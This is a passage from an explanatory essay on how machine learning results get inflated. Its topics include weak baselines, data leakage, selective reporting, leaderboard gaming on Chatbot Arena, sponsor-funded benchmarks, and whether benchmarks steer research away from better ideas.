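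In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for this mistake and a second one, comparing against an inefficient conventional method. Of the 76 papers they found that claimed to beat a conventional method on fluid-related equations, they judged that 60 (79%) had made at least one of these mistakes. They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method did better in seven. One network that had seemed about 1,000 times faster turned out to be ten times slower. Another was still faster, but by seven times instead of 1,000. They chose the ten mainly from well-known papers with weak baselines, so the seven-in-ten rate does not apply to the whole field.

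These audits cover papers from before 2024, but the choice of baseline still matters. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) examines how much models gain from writing out their reasoning, compared with answering directly. The tester can either request a direct answer or force one. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, switching between these two baselines changed which model gained more in 142 of 406 pairs when answers had to match the key strictly, and in 84 pairs under a looser matching rule. The choices of baseline and matching rule, though defensible, can therefore determine which model seems to benefit more from reasoning.

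### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches a model before the test. Contamination of a language model's training data is one form, but others can be much less obvious. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 gene measurements for each of 60 patients and wants to predict who will relapse. Even if no gene is related to relapse, some will match the outcomes by chance. If the researcher picks the 20 best-matching genes using all 60 patients, and only then sets 12 patients aside as a test, the model will seem to predict relapse in those 12 because their outcomes were used to pick the genes.

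In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected surveys that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their 2022 preprint gave the number as 329. By May 2024, a running list hosted by Princeton University included 648 affected papers in 30 fields. In 2023, AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reported leakage in a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that already had more than 600 citations.

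These counts cover only known cases, so they do not show what share of all papers have the problem. The surveys behind them found widely different rates. According to the preprint, one medical review found pitfalls in 27 of 71 papers, and a radiology review found them in all 62.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper that claimed this advantage had leakage. When the two researchers corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better.

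More recent work shows that some leaks matter far more than others. Roth found that slips such as rescaling the data before setting the test cases aside, which textbooks often warn against, changed AUC by no more than about 0.005. Copies of test cases in the training data could raise AUC by more than 0.07 in extreme conditions, and had a larger effect on models that memorise easily. Choosing variables with the help of the test data, as in the gene example, added 0.018 on average when there were many variables for each row, and almost nothing otherwise.

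The effect also depends on the dataset. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested the common shortcut of replacing a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in it. Including the test cases in those averages raised AUC by almost 0.10 on one dataset. It made no difference on a wine dataset, where the score without leakage was already nearly perfect. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), a model for reading tissue slides scored 3 to 8 points higher on the contaminated part of a test than on the clean part. The clean part was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

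### Failures that go unreported

A researcher who makes none of these mistakes can still mislead readers by reporting only the experiments that worked. McGreivy and Hakim sampled papers that use machine learning to solve such equations. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. Some papers gave running times for only some of their equations. Three compared their method with a strong baseline in the main text but a weaker one in the abstract.

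They also examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that specialists know to be slower than conventional methods for this task. Only five of the 60 mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat conventional methods. Part of this difference comes from how the papers were selected, because only papers that made such a comparison could be among the 76. Seven of the 60 made the comparison somewhere, five of them in the abstract. The other 53 left it out, which is more telling, though some researchers may have thought that everybody already knew the answer.

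### How careless methods spread

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a computer model to show why researchers may keep using methods that produce false results, even if nobody cheats or responds deliberately to incentives. The model works like an evolutionary algorithm in which laboratories are the candidates and credit for publications is their fitness.

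There are 100 laboratories, each with a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. Careful work takes longer, so in each round a laboratory starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

One in ten new hypotheses is true. A laboratory confirms a true hypothesis with probability W, called its power, and wrongly confirms a false one with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the model, more effort means fewer false positives. Journals accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round, the model draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most credit founds a new laboratory, which inherits its parent's methods with occasional small random changes.

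With power fixed at 0.8, these formulas give the following results for three levels of effort:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies per 100 rounds | 62.5 | 76.5 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Papers per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 | 68 |
| Papers with true findings | 5.0 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 69% | 88% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes two and a half times as much as one with an effort of 75, so it has more successors. When effort evolves from a starting level of 75, it falls and the share of false findings rises. The low-effort laboratories also publish slightly more true findings, but readers have to pick them out from many more false ones.

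Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. In one version, a laboratory lost 100 times as much credit when its finding failed to replicate as it gained for a new finding. Effort still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection and earned the most credit. Those few had the most successors because the model always copies the laboratory with the most credit among the ten it draws.

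The result depends on the assumptions that researchers earn credit only from publications and replications, and that journals never accept a negative result about a new hypothesis. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees also judge the quality of research, which may be enough to offset the pressure in some fields. The model predicts that methods get worse, but their historical evidence shows only that methods failed to improve. Across 44 reviews of social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011, studies had on average only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no improvement over time.

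*The natural selection of good science* (2020) replies that laboratories can also put effort into theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. In that model, theory can restore careful practice even without replication. The formulas above show part of the reason. If half of new hypotheses are true, instead of one in ten, the laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes only 1.4 times as much as the one with an effort of 75. The original model therefore applies best to fields where people try many ideas with little reason to expect any to work, as in some machine learning research. Replication should be easier there, since it may only require running code, but the audit of recommender systems could reproduce only seven of 18 papers.

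### Sceptics make choices too

Researchers who set out to show that a result is inflated have the same freedom. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned several simple methods but did not retune the neural networks, which gave the simple methods more chances to score well. On one dataset, the best simple method beat the Collaborative Memory Network by only 82.3% to 80.7%, and the extra tuning could account for some of that lead. It cannot explain the result on Epinions, where recommending the most popular items did better than the network, because that method has no settings to tune.

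A much more public dispute began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, accuracy fell to nearly zero, and near that point the models also began to write less reasoning. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

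Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the puzzles had no solution in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, subject to rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the Apple team scored models as failing these puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the same limit. The error is serious, but it does not explain all the River Crossing failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

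Lawsen also argued that models were running out of room to write their answers, but at the sizes where they began to fail, a full answer was far shorter than the limit of 64,000 tokens (pieces of text). Eight discs take 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens at about ten per move. Lawsen's revised comment suggests instead that models chose to stop early, and quotes output from one model that says so.

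A stronger criticism is that the Apple team counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and the discs ended up in the right place. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will solve the five-disc puzzle (31 moves) 73% of the time, the eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time, and the ten-disc puzzle (1,023 moves) about once in 30,000 attempts. A graph of these scores would show a collapse even though the model's skill at each move was constant. Constant skill cannot fully explain the results, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with twelve discs than with ten. But the drop in accuracy alone is poor evidence of a sudden failure of reasoning.

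Lawsen reported that several models did very well on 15 discs when asked to write a short program that prints the moves. There were too few trials for firm conclusions, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models may have remembered. As with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a tester has to decide whether to score the model alone or with its software. In an article by The Decoder, the researcher Lawrence Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model without the code tools that ordinary chatbots provide. There is reason to remove the tools when studying what a network can do unaided, but not when predicting what AI products can do.

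According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called the comment a joke full of errors and was surprised by how many people took it seriously. Readers who disliked Apple's conclusion had accepted a weak rebuttal, much as enthusiasts accept a weak baseline. The comment's point about River Crossing is still correct.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman warned that researchers who want to counter hype often overstate the limits of current systems, for example by citing failures of models that better ones have already replaced. He argued that this damages their credibility and leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems. Apple's results should therefore be read as evidence about particular models from early 2025 working without tools, not as evidence of a permanent limit.

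### How well the remedies work

Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, the comparison and the measure of success before running the experiment. It prevents researchers from quietly switching metrics or datasets afterwards. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are. This would address unreported failures, and reviewers could object to a weak baseline before researchers ran the experiment. Their case rests on the experience of other sciences, not on a trial in machine learning. Roth used a lighter version, recording predictions for 13 of the experiments in advance, so readers can see that ten came true and three did not.

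The evidence for tuning baselines properly is more direct, because a stronger baseline often changed the winner in the audits of recommender systems and fluid equations. Giving every method the same tuning budget is easy to check, but it may be unfair if one method has many more settings than another. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each model separately and then keeping them the same across tasks. In either case, researchers need to report how much tuning each method received.

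Error bars help if researchers calculate them correctly. For the small model on the AIME exam, averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from 4.8 points to about 1.5, enough to expose most of the false gains. But this error reflects only the variation between random seeds, and 30 questions are still a small sample of mathematics. A common formula can also make results look more certain than they are. Roth checked 95% intervals from cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of a dataset in turn, and found that they contained the true value only 55% of the time. A more conservative formula raised this to about 87%.

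Shared code makes errors easier to find but does not prevent them. All seven recommender papers that the auditors could reproduce had working code available, yet simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. Without the code, nobody could have run that comparison under the original conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan found that none of the errors in the civil war papers could be seen from the text alone.

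They propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" that asks about each type of leakage, and judge that it would have made the errors in every civil war paper detectable. This is encouraging, but they already knew what the errors were when they made this judgement. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on Princeton University's *REFORMS*, a broader checklist for research that uses machine learning. Expert agreement is a reasonable basis for a checklist, but it does not show that people who fill one in make fewer mistakes.

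Smaldino and McElreath would expect any of these remedies to have limited effect while careers depend on publication counts, because laboratories that do the minimum will still produce more papers. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that funders pay specialists to set challenge problems, as biologists did with a long-running contest to predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers would choose the test and the measure of success, so competitors would have fewer ways to favour their own methods.

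## How do AI companies choose which scores to publish?

Even when an outsider sets the test, a company can choose which of its models to submit and which results to publish. Much of the evidence about these choices comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and later became LMArena. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

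### From votes to a rating

A visitor to the Arena types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because the public supplies the questions, there is no fixed answer key for a model to memorise.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

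P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A should beat B two times in three and C four times in five, even if users have never compared A with C. The leaderboard shows these strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead about 51%. Users can therefore like two models almost equally even when the models are several places apart.

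### Twenty-seven private entries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. The Arena let developers test unreleased models under invented names, and published scores only for the models they later released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 models that Meta tested privately in the three months before it launched Llama 4, a family of language models, in April 2025. Google tested ten in the same period, and academic laboratories tested none.

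If Meta's 27 entries had all been equally good, the highest measured score would on average have been about two standard errors above the true value, because the top score is likely to be one that noise pushed up. The standard error is roughly 6 points after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, so picking the best entry would add about 13 points, or about 22 after only 1,000 votes. A 13-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%. Users would hardly notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places.

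Singh and colleagues checked this by entering their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so voters may really have preferred one version. A developer who publishes the higher of two such scores is selecting partly for luck as well as quality.

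### Unequal access to users' questions

Developers also see what the Arena's visitors ask their models in each contest. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. One reason is that the Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI were in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

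This data is useful because visitors repeat requests. In a sample of requests to the researchers' own models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from the Arena. They tested the copies on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. A copy wins on ArenaHard when another language model prefers its answer to one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

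| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% gain reported in the paper's abstract. Singh and colleagues interpret it as overfitting, because MMLU scores did not improve. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so it is a poor test of whether the model got better at answering open-ended requests in general. The trained copies may have become more useful to people who ask the sort of thing Arena visitors ask.

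The Arena also almost stopped showing many older models. Singh and colleagues found 205 such models, although the Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This affects the ratings because the questions change, and a model that left early keeps a rating it earned mostly on other questions. Russian requests, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and a gradually changing task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

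### Which of the Arena's objections hold

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Both sides had something at stake. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its researchers worked for Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard.

LMArena is right that the 112% figure does not apply to the Arena itself, where people do the voting. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its ranking of models correlates 98.6% with the Arena's. But a correlation among existing models is weak evidence about a model newly trained on very similar requests.

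LMArena also objects to a simulation in which private testing raised a score by about 100 points. The size of that gain depends on how much the researchers assumed variants differ. The paper gives two figures, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty, which imply quite different amounts of variation. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 that the rough calculation above would give. LMArena has the better case on how much luck alone raises a score.

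The claim that the bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive is less convincing. If the 3,000 votes that gave an entry its lucky boost stay in the pool, three-fifths of that boost remains after 2,000 new votes. LMArena correctly points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, but this does not answer the complaint, because a developer who can enter twice and publish only the higher score gains from that noise.

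On fairness, LMArena replies that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. It also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants. That promise suggests the earlier rules were unclear, and smaller laboratories may not have known they could do this.

LMArena's May 2025 policy addressed some of the criticism. LMArena promised to publish a list of retired models starting in June and to release all votes behind the public leaderboard starting in July. If a developer tests more than ten variants at once, the winner's score is labelled provisional until it receives 2,000 votes after release. A developer who tests exactly ten avoids that label and can still expect a bonus of about 10 points. The policy did not adopt the researchers' main recommendation, to publish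 the score of every private entry.

### Llama 4

Luck among equal entries cannot explain what happened with Llama 4. Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and announced an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes in its conference abstract, without naming Meta, that this put Maverick second on the leaderboard. People who downloaded Maverick found it less impressive, and some suspected that Meta had trained it on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this on 7 April and blamed the uneven quality on software that still needed adjusting. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants.

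The next day, the Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a version customised to please human voters. The Arena also published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests and added the downloadable version, which was in about 32nd place within days.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A company that does this can publish a set of scores that no single model achieves. If one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and another scores 60 and 80, the company can publish 80 for both.

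LeCun was senior enough to know, but he had said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. His remark supports the accusation that Meta picked versions to suit the tests. It does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because entering a different model for each test is not the same as training on the questions. Meta is known to have entered a customised model in the Arena, but is still only suspected of training on test questions.

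### Companies with a stake in the test

A company can also fund a benchmark on which it reports scores. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Only then did Epoch AI disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

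OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to its problems, and this was disclosed late, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on them. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but that version was different and used less computing, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. A sponsor could also benefit without breaking a promise not to train on the problems, since seeing them shows its researchers what kind of mathematics to train a model on. The best safeguard is a set of problems that the sponsor never sees, which Epoch AI said it was preparing.

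Humanity's Last Exam raises a similar question, with less evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the exam had more than 3,000 questions, on subjects from rocket science to philosophy, and that OpenAI's deep research agent answered 26.6% of them correctly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the exam with Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. Meta hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in June 2025 as part of a $14 billion deal, and he now leads its AI work. This is a reason to ask who at Meta has seen the exam's private questions, but there is no public evidence that the company has used them.

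### Goals that companies set and grade

Companies now also publish measures of how far AI has taken over their own research, and they usually choose the test as well as the score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as one that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person days. Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result.

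The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system "can" carry out such tasks whether it finishes one in ten or nine in ten. Much of the evidence also measured activity. By mid-August, agents were working about 3.1 hours for every hour a researcher worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this does not mean 3.1 times as much research. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the available computing power had grown too. Fortune (2026) adds that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

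OpenAI's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. If agents succeeded at 40 of 100 tasks, failed at 40 and had uncertain outcomes on 20, such a chart would show a 50% success rate, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

A second OpenAI report, in November, was more informative because it estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A month after OpenAI declared the intern goal met, agents still failed to finish most day-long tasks alone. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which allows human direction, but many readers would expect more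 of an intern.

Researchers changed what they delegated, so the rise may reflect easier tasks, better agents or both. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports success rates of 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for complex code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated 30 checks and 70 coding tasks, agents would complete about 41% of them. With 60 checks and 40 coding tasks, the same agents would complete about 57%. Comparing March with October separately for each kind of task would show how much the agents themselves had improved. However, the 25% figure is unflattering, and a company that wanted only to impress could have left it out.

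### Letting an outsider look

Anthropic let METR examine its evidence for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR's staff reviewed scores for unreleased models and data on computing and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

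The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that someone looking only at the released models could instead see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Which models a company releases therefore affects what outsiders conclude about its pace.

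The assessment also shows how a company's wording can leave out important information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a low figure is reassuring in a risk report, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

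An outsider can also reject weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. Informal polls in October illustrate the problem with staff surveys. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, six times METR's estimate of the speedup in the company's progress. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run.

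Anthropic kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it did accept free use of its models, and it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped, midway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. An outside assessor with a legal right to see such records would not need the company's permission to finish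 the check.

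## Do benchmarks steer research away from better ideas?

Even if every company reported its scores honestly, benchmarks could do harm by determining which ideas researchers work on. Daniel Trosten, a machine learning researcher at UiT in Norway, writes that in most papers on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), researchers justify a new method by testing it on a few well-known datasets and reporting that it beats everything published before. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the requirement to justify methods this way the "iron rule" of machine learning, a name they take from Hardt.

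A conference that accepts only record scores puts ideas that need time at a disadvantage. Suppose method A scores 70% today and gains one percentage point each time computing power doubles, while method B scores 60% and gains three. B catches up after five doublings, when computers are 32 times as powerful. Until then the conference will keep rejecting B, and its inventors may give up.

Benchmarks steer research away from better ideas only if scores decide what researchers pursue and some of the ideas they drop are better than the ones they keep. The first condition is much easier to document than the second.

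### Rewarding progress in a maze

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports the best-known experiment behind the charge. A simulated robot has a fixed time to get from one point in a maze to another. A small neural network steers it, using six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that detect the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm breeds the networks.

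In one version of the experiment, a robot's fitness depends on how close it is to the goal when time runs out. The maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, so robots that enter them score well. A robot that sets off along the real route, which at first leads away from the goal, scores worse and leaves fewer offspring.

The other version, called novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of a robot x is

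ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where the μᵢ are the k robots that finished nearest to it, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier ones, and dist is the squared distance between two finishing points. With k = 3, a robot in a crowded dead end might have neighbours 1, 1 and 2 units away and score 2. One that comes out in an empty corridor, with neighbours 5, 6 and 7 units away, scores about 37. Once a dead end is full, finishing there earns almost nothing, so the population spreads out.

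Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that chose parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Reward | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress was no better than choosing at random. In the medium maze, rewarding progress always worked eventually, but took about three times as many trials as novelty search (56,334 against 18,274 on average). Novelty search also produced better walking in a simulated two-legged robot. Its best walkers covered an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres when fitness was the distance covered.

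The last column shows a limit of novelty search. Without the outer walls, a robot can always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, and it learns nothing about the maze. Both methods nearly always failed in this maze, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective.

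### From robots to research

They do, however, extend the argument well beyond robots. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, a second paper by the same pair, argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative a measure of progress towards it becomes. It also points out that natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art have no single fixed goal. Stanley and Lehman present the argument to a general audience in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They describe achievement as a search through possibilities, in which a painter, for example, finds a masterpiece among all possible images. Setting a target and measuring progress may improve a golf swing, they say, but helps less with larger ambitions. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, applies the criticism to evolutionary computing itself, where researchers perpetuate the habit of pursuing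 objectives by praising algorithms that reach established benchmarks.

Research resembles the maze in that a method may have to go through years of poor scores before it becomes useful, and a field that rewards only the best current score will discourage anyone from working on it for that long. But the evolutionary algorithm receives only one number for each robot, whereas researchers can work out why a method failed, and some persist because they think they know what it lacks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and others kept working on neural networks for years while most of the field preferred other methods.

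Novelty search also got help from how Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour. They defined it as the place where the robot finished, and the goal was a place. When they defined behaviour as distance from the goal instead, so that robots on opposite sides of it could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Nobody knows which differences between research ideas matter in this way. A paper can also be new and useless in endless ways, so research seems more like the maze with missing walls.

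Each trial also took little computing time. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials to solve the hard maze, and a research field cannot try 35,000 ideas that each take a year. The program still had to check every robot against the goal to know when to stop. A field that rewarded only originality would also need a test to find out which of its ideas worked. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find rough solutions and an objective to refine them.

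The experiment therefore shows that pursuing a sensible measure of progress can be worse than ignoring it. We would need evidence about the field itself to know whether AI research resembles the medium maze, where the measure only slows the search, or the hard one.

### Fewer datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how much researchers concentrate on a few datasets. They used Papers With Code, an online catalogue, to see which datasets appeared in 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

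The median task had a coefficient of 0.60 in 2020. A task would have that coefficient if 100 uses were split 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 among five datasets. After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. That is roughly the change from a split of 47, 24, 14, 10 and 5 to the one above. The trend was weaker in language processing.

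Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. In more than half of computer vision tasks, such datasets accounted for at least 71.9% of dataset use. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their methods on data made for image generation. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all dataset use, which gives those institutions considerable influence over what the field works on.

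Some concentration is healthy, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers need shared data to compare methods, and few institutions can afford to collect medical records or logs from self-driving cars. The figures also count datasets rather than ideas, and a hundred very different methods could compete on ImageNet. The figures therefore show that scores shape what researchers test on, but not that scores shape what researchers invent.

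### Two lotteries

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue that a method may look superior because it happens to suit the tasks the field has settled on. One of their tests used SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages scores on eight language tasks. They ranked 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six models came first at least once, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed in their top three.

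Only six of the 55 models came first, whereas about 40 would have won at least once if first place had gone to a random model each time. The choice of tasks decided which of a few strong models came first, but it did not put weak ones on top. Most of the 55 were variants of one basic design, the Transformer. The result gives good reason to distrust small leads, but much less reason to think the field has pursued the wrong kind of model.

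The effect of a win on later research may matter more. Dehghani and colleagues describe research as a search over a fitness surface, much like an evolutionary algorithm's. When a type of model becomes fashionable, more people tune it and find better settings, so its scores rise further. They ask how much progress researchers would have made if they had spent the same time, talent and computing power on another type. A type that first led by luck could become better than its rivals through this extra work, and later benchmarks would then be correct to rank it first.

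Hooker (2020) describes a related kind of luck in *The Hardware Lottery*, where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. The main example is neural networks, which lost out for decades because they did not suit what was available. Hooker warns that the problem is getting worse, because companies now design chips for particular kinds of computation, and ideas that do not suit those chips are increasingly expensive to try.

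### AI research before benchmarks

AI research from the 1950s to the 1980s was somewhat like the alternative that critics of benchmarks sometimes assume, in which researchers explore freely and wise colleagues judge their work. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes what happened in that period.

The US defence research agency DARPA gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote, its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. They judged presentations by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as moving virtual blocks, and promised that the methods would extend to real problems. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, called this inference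 "the fallacy of the first step".

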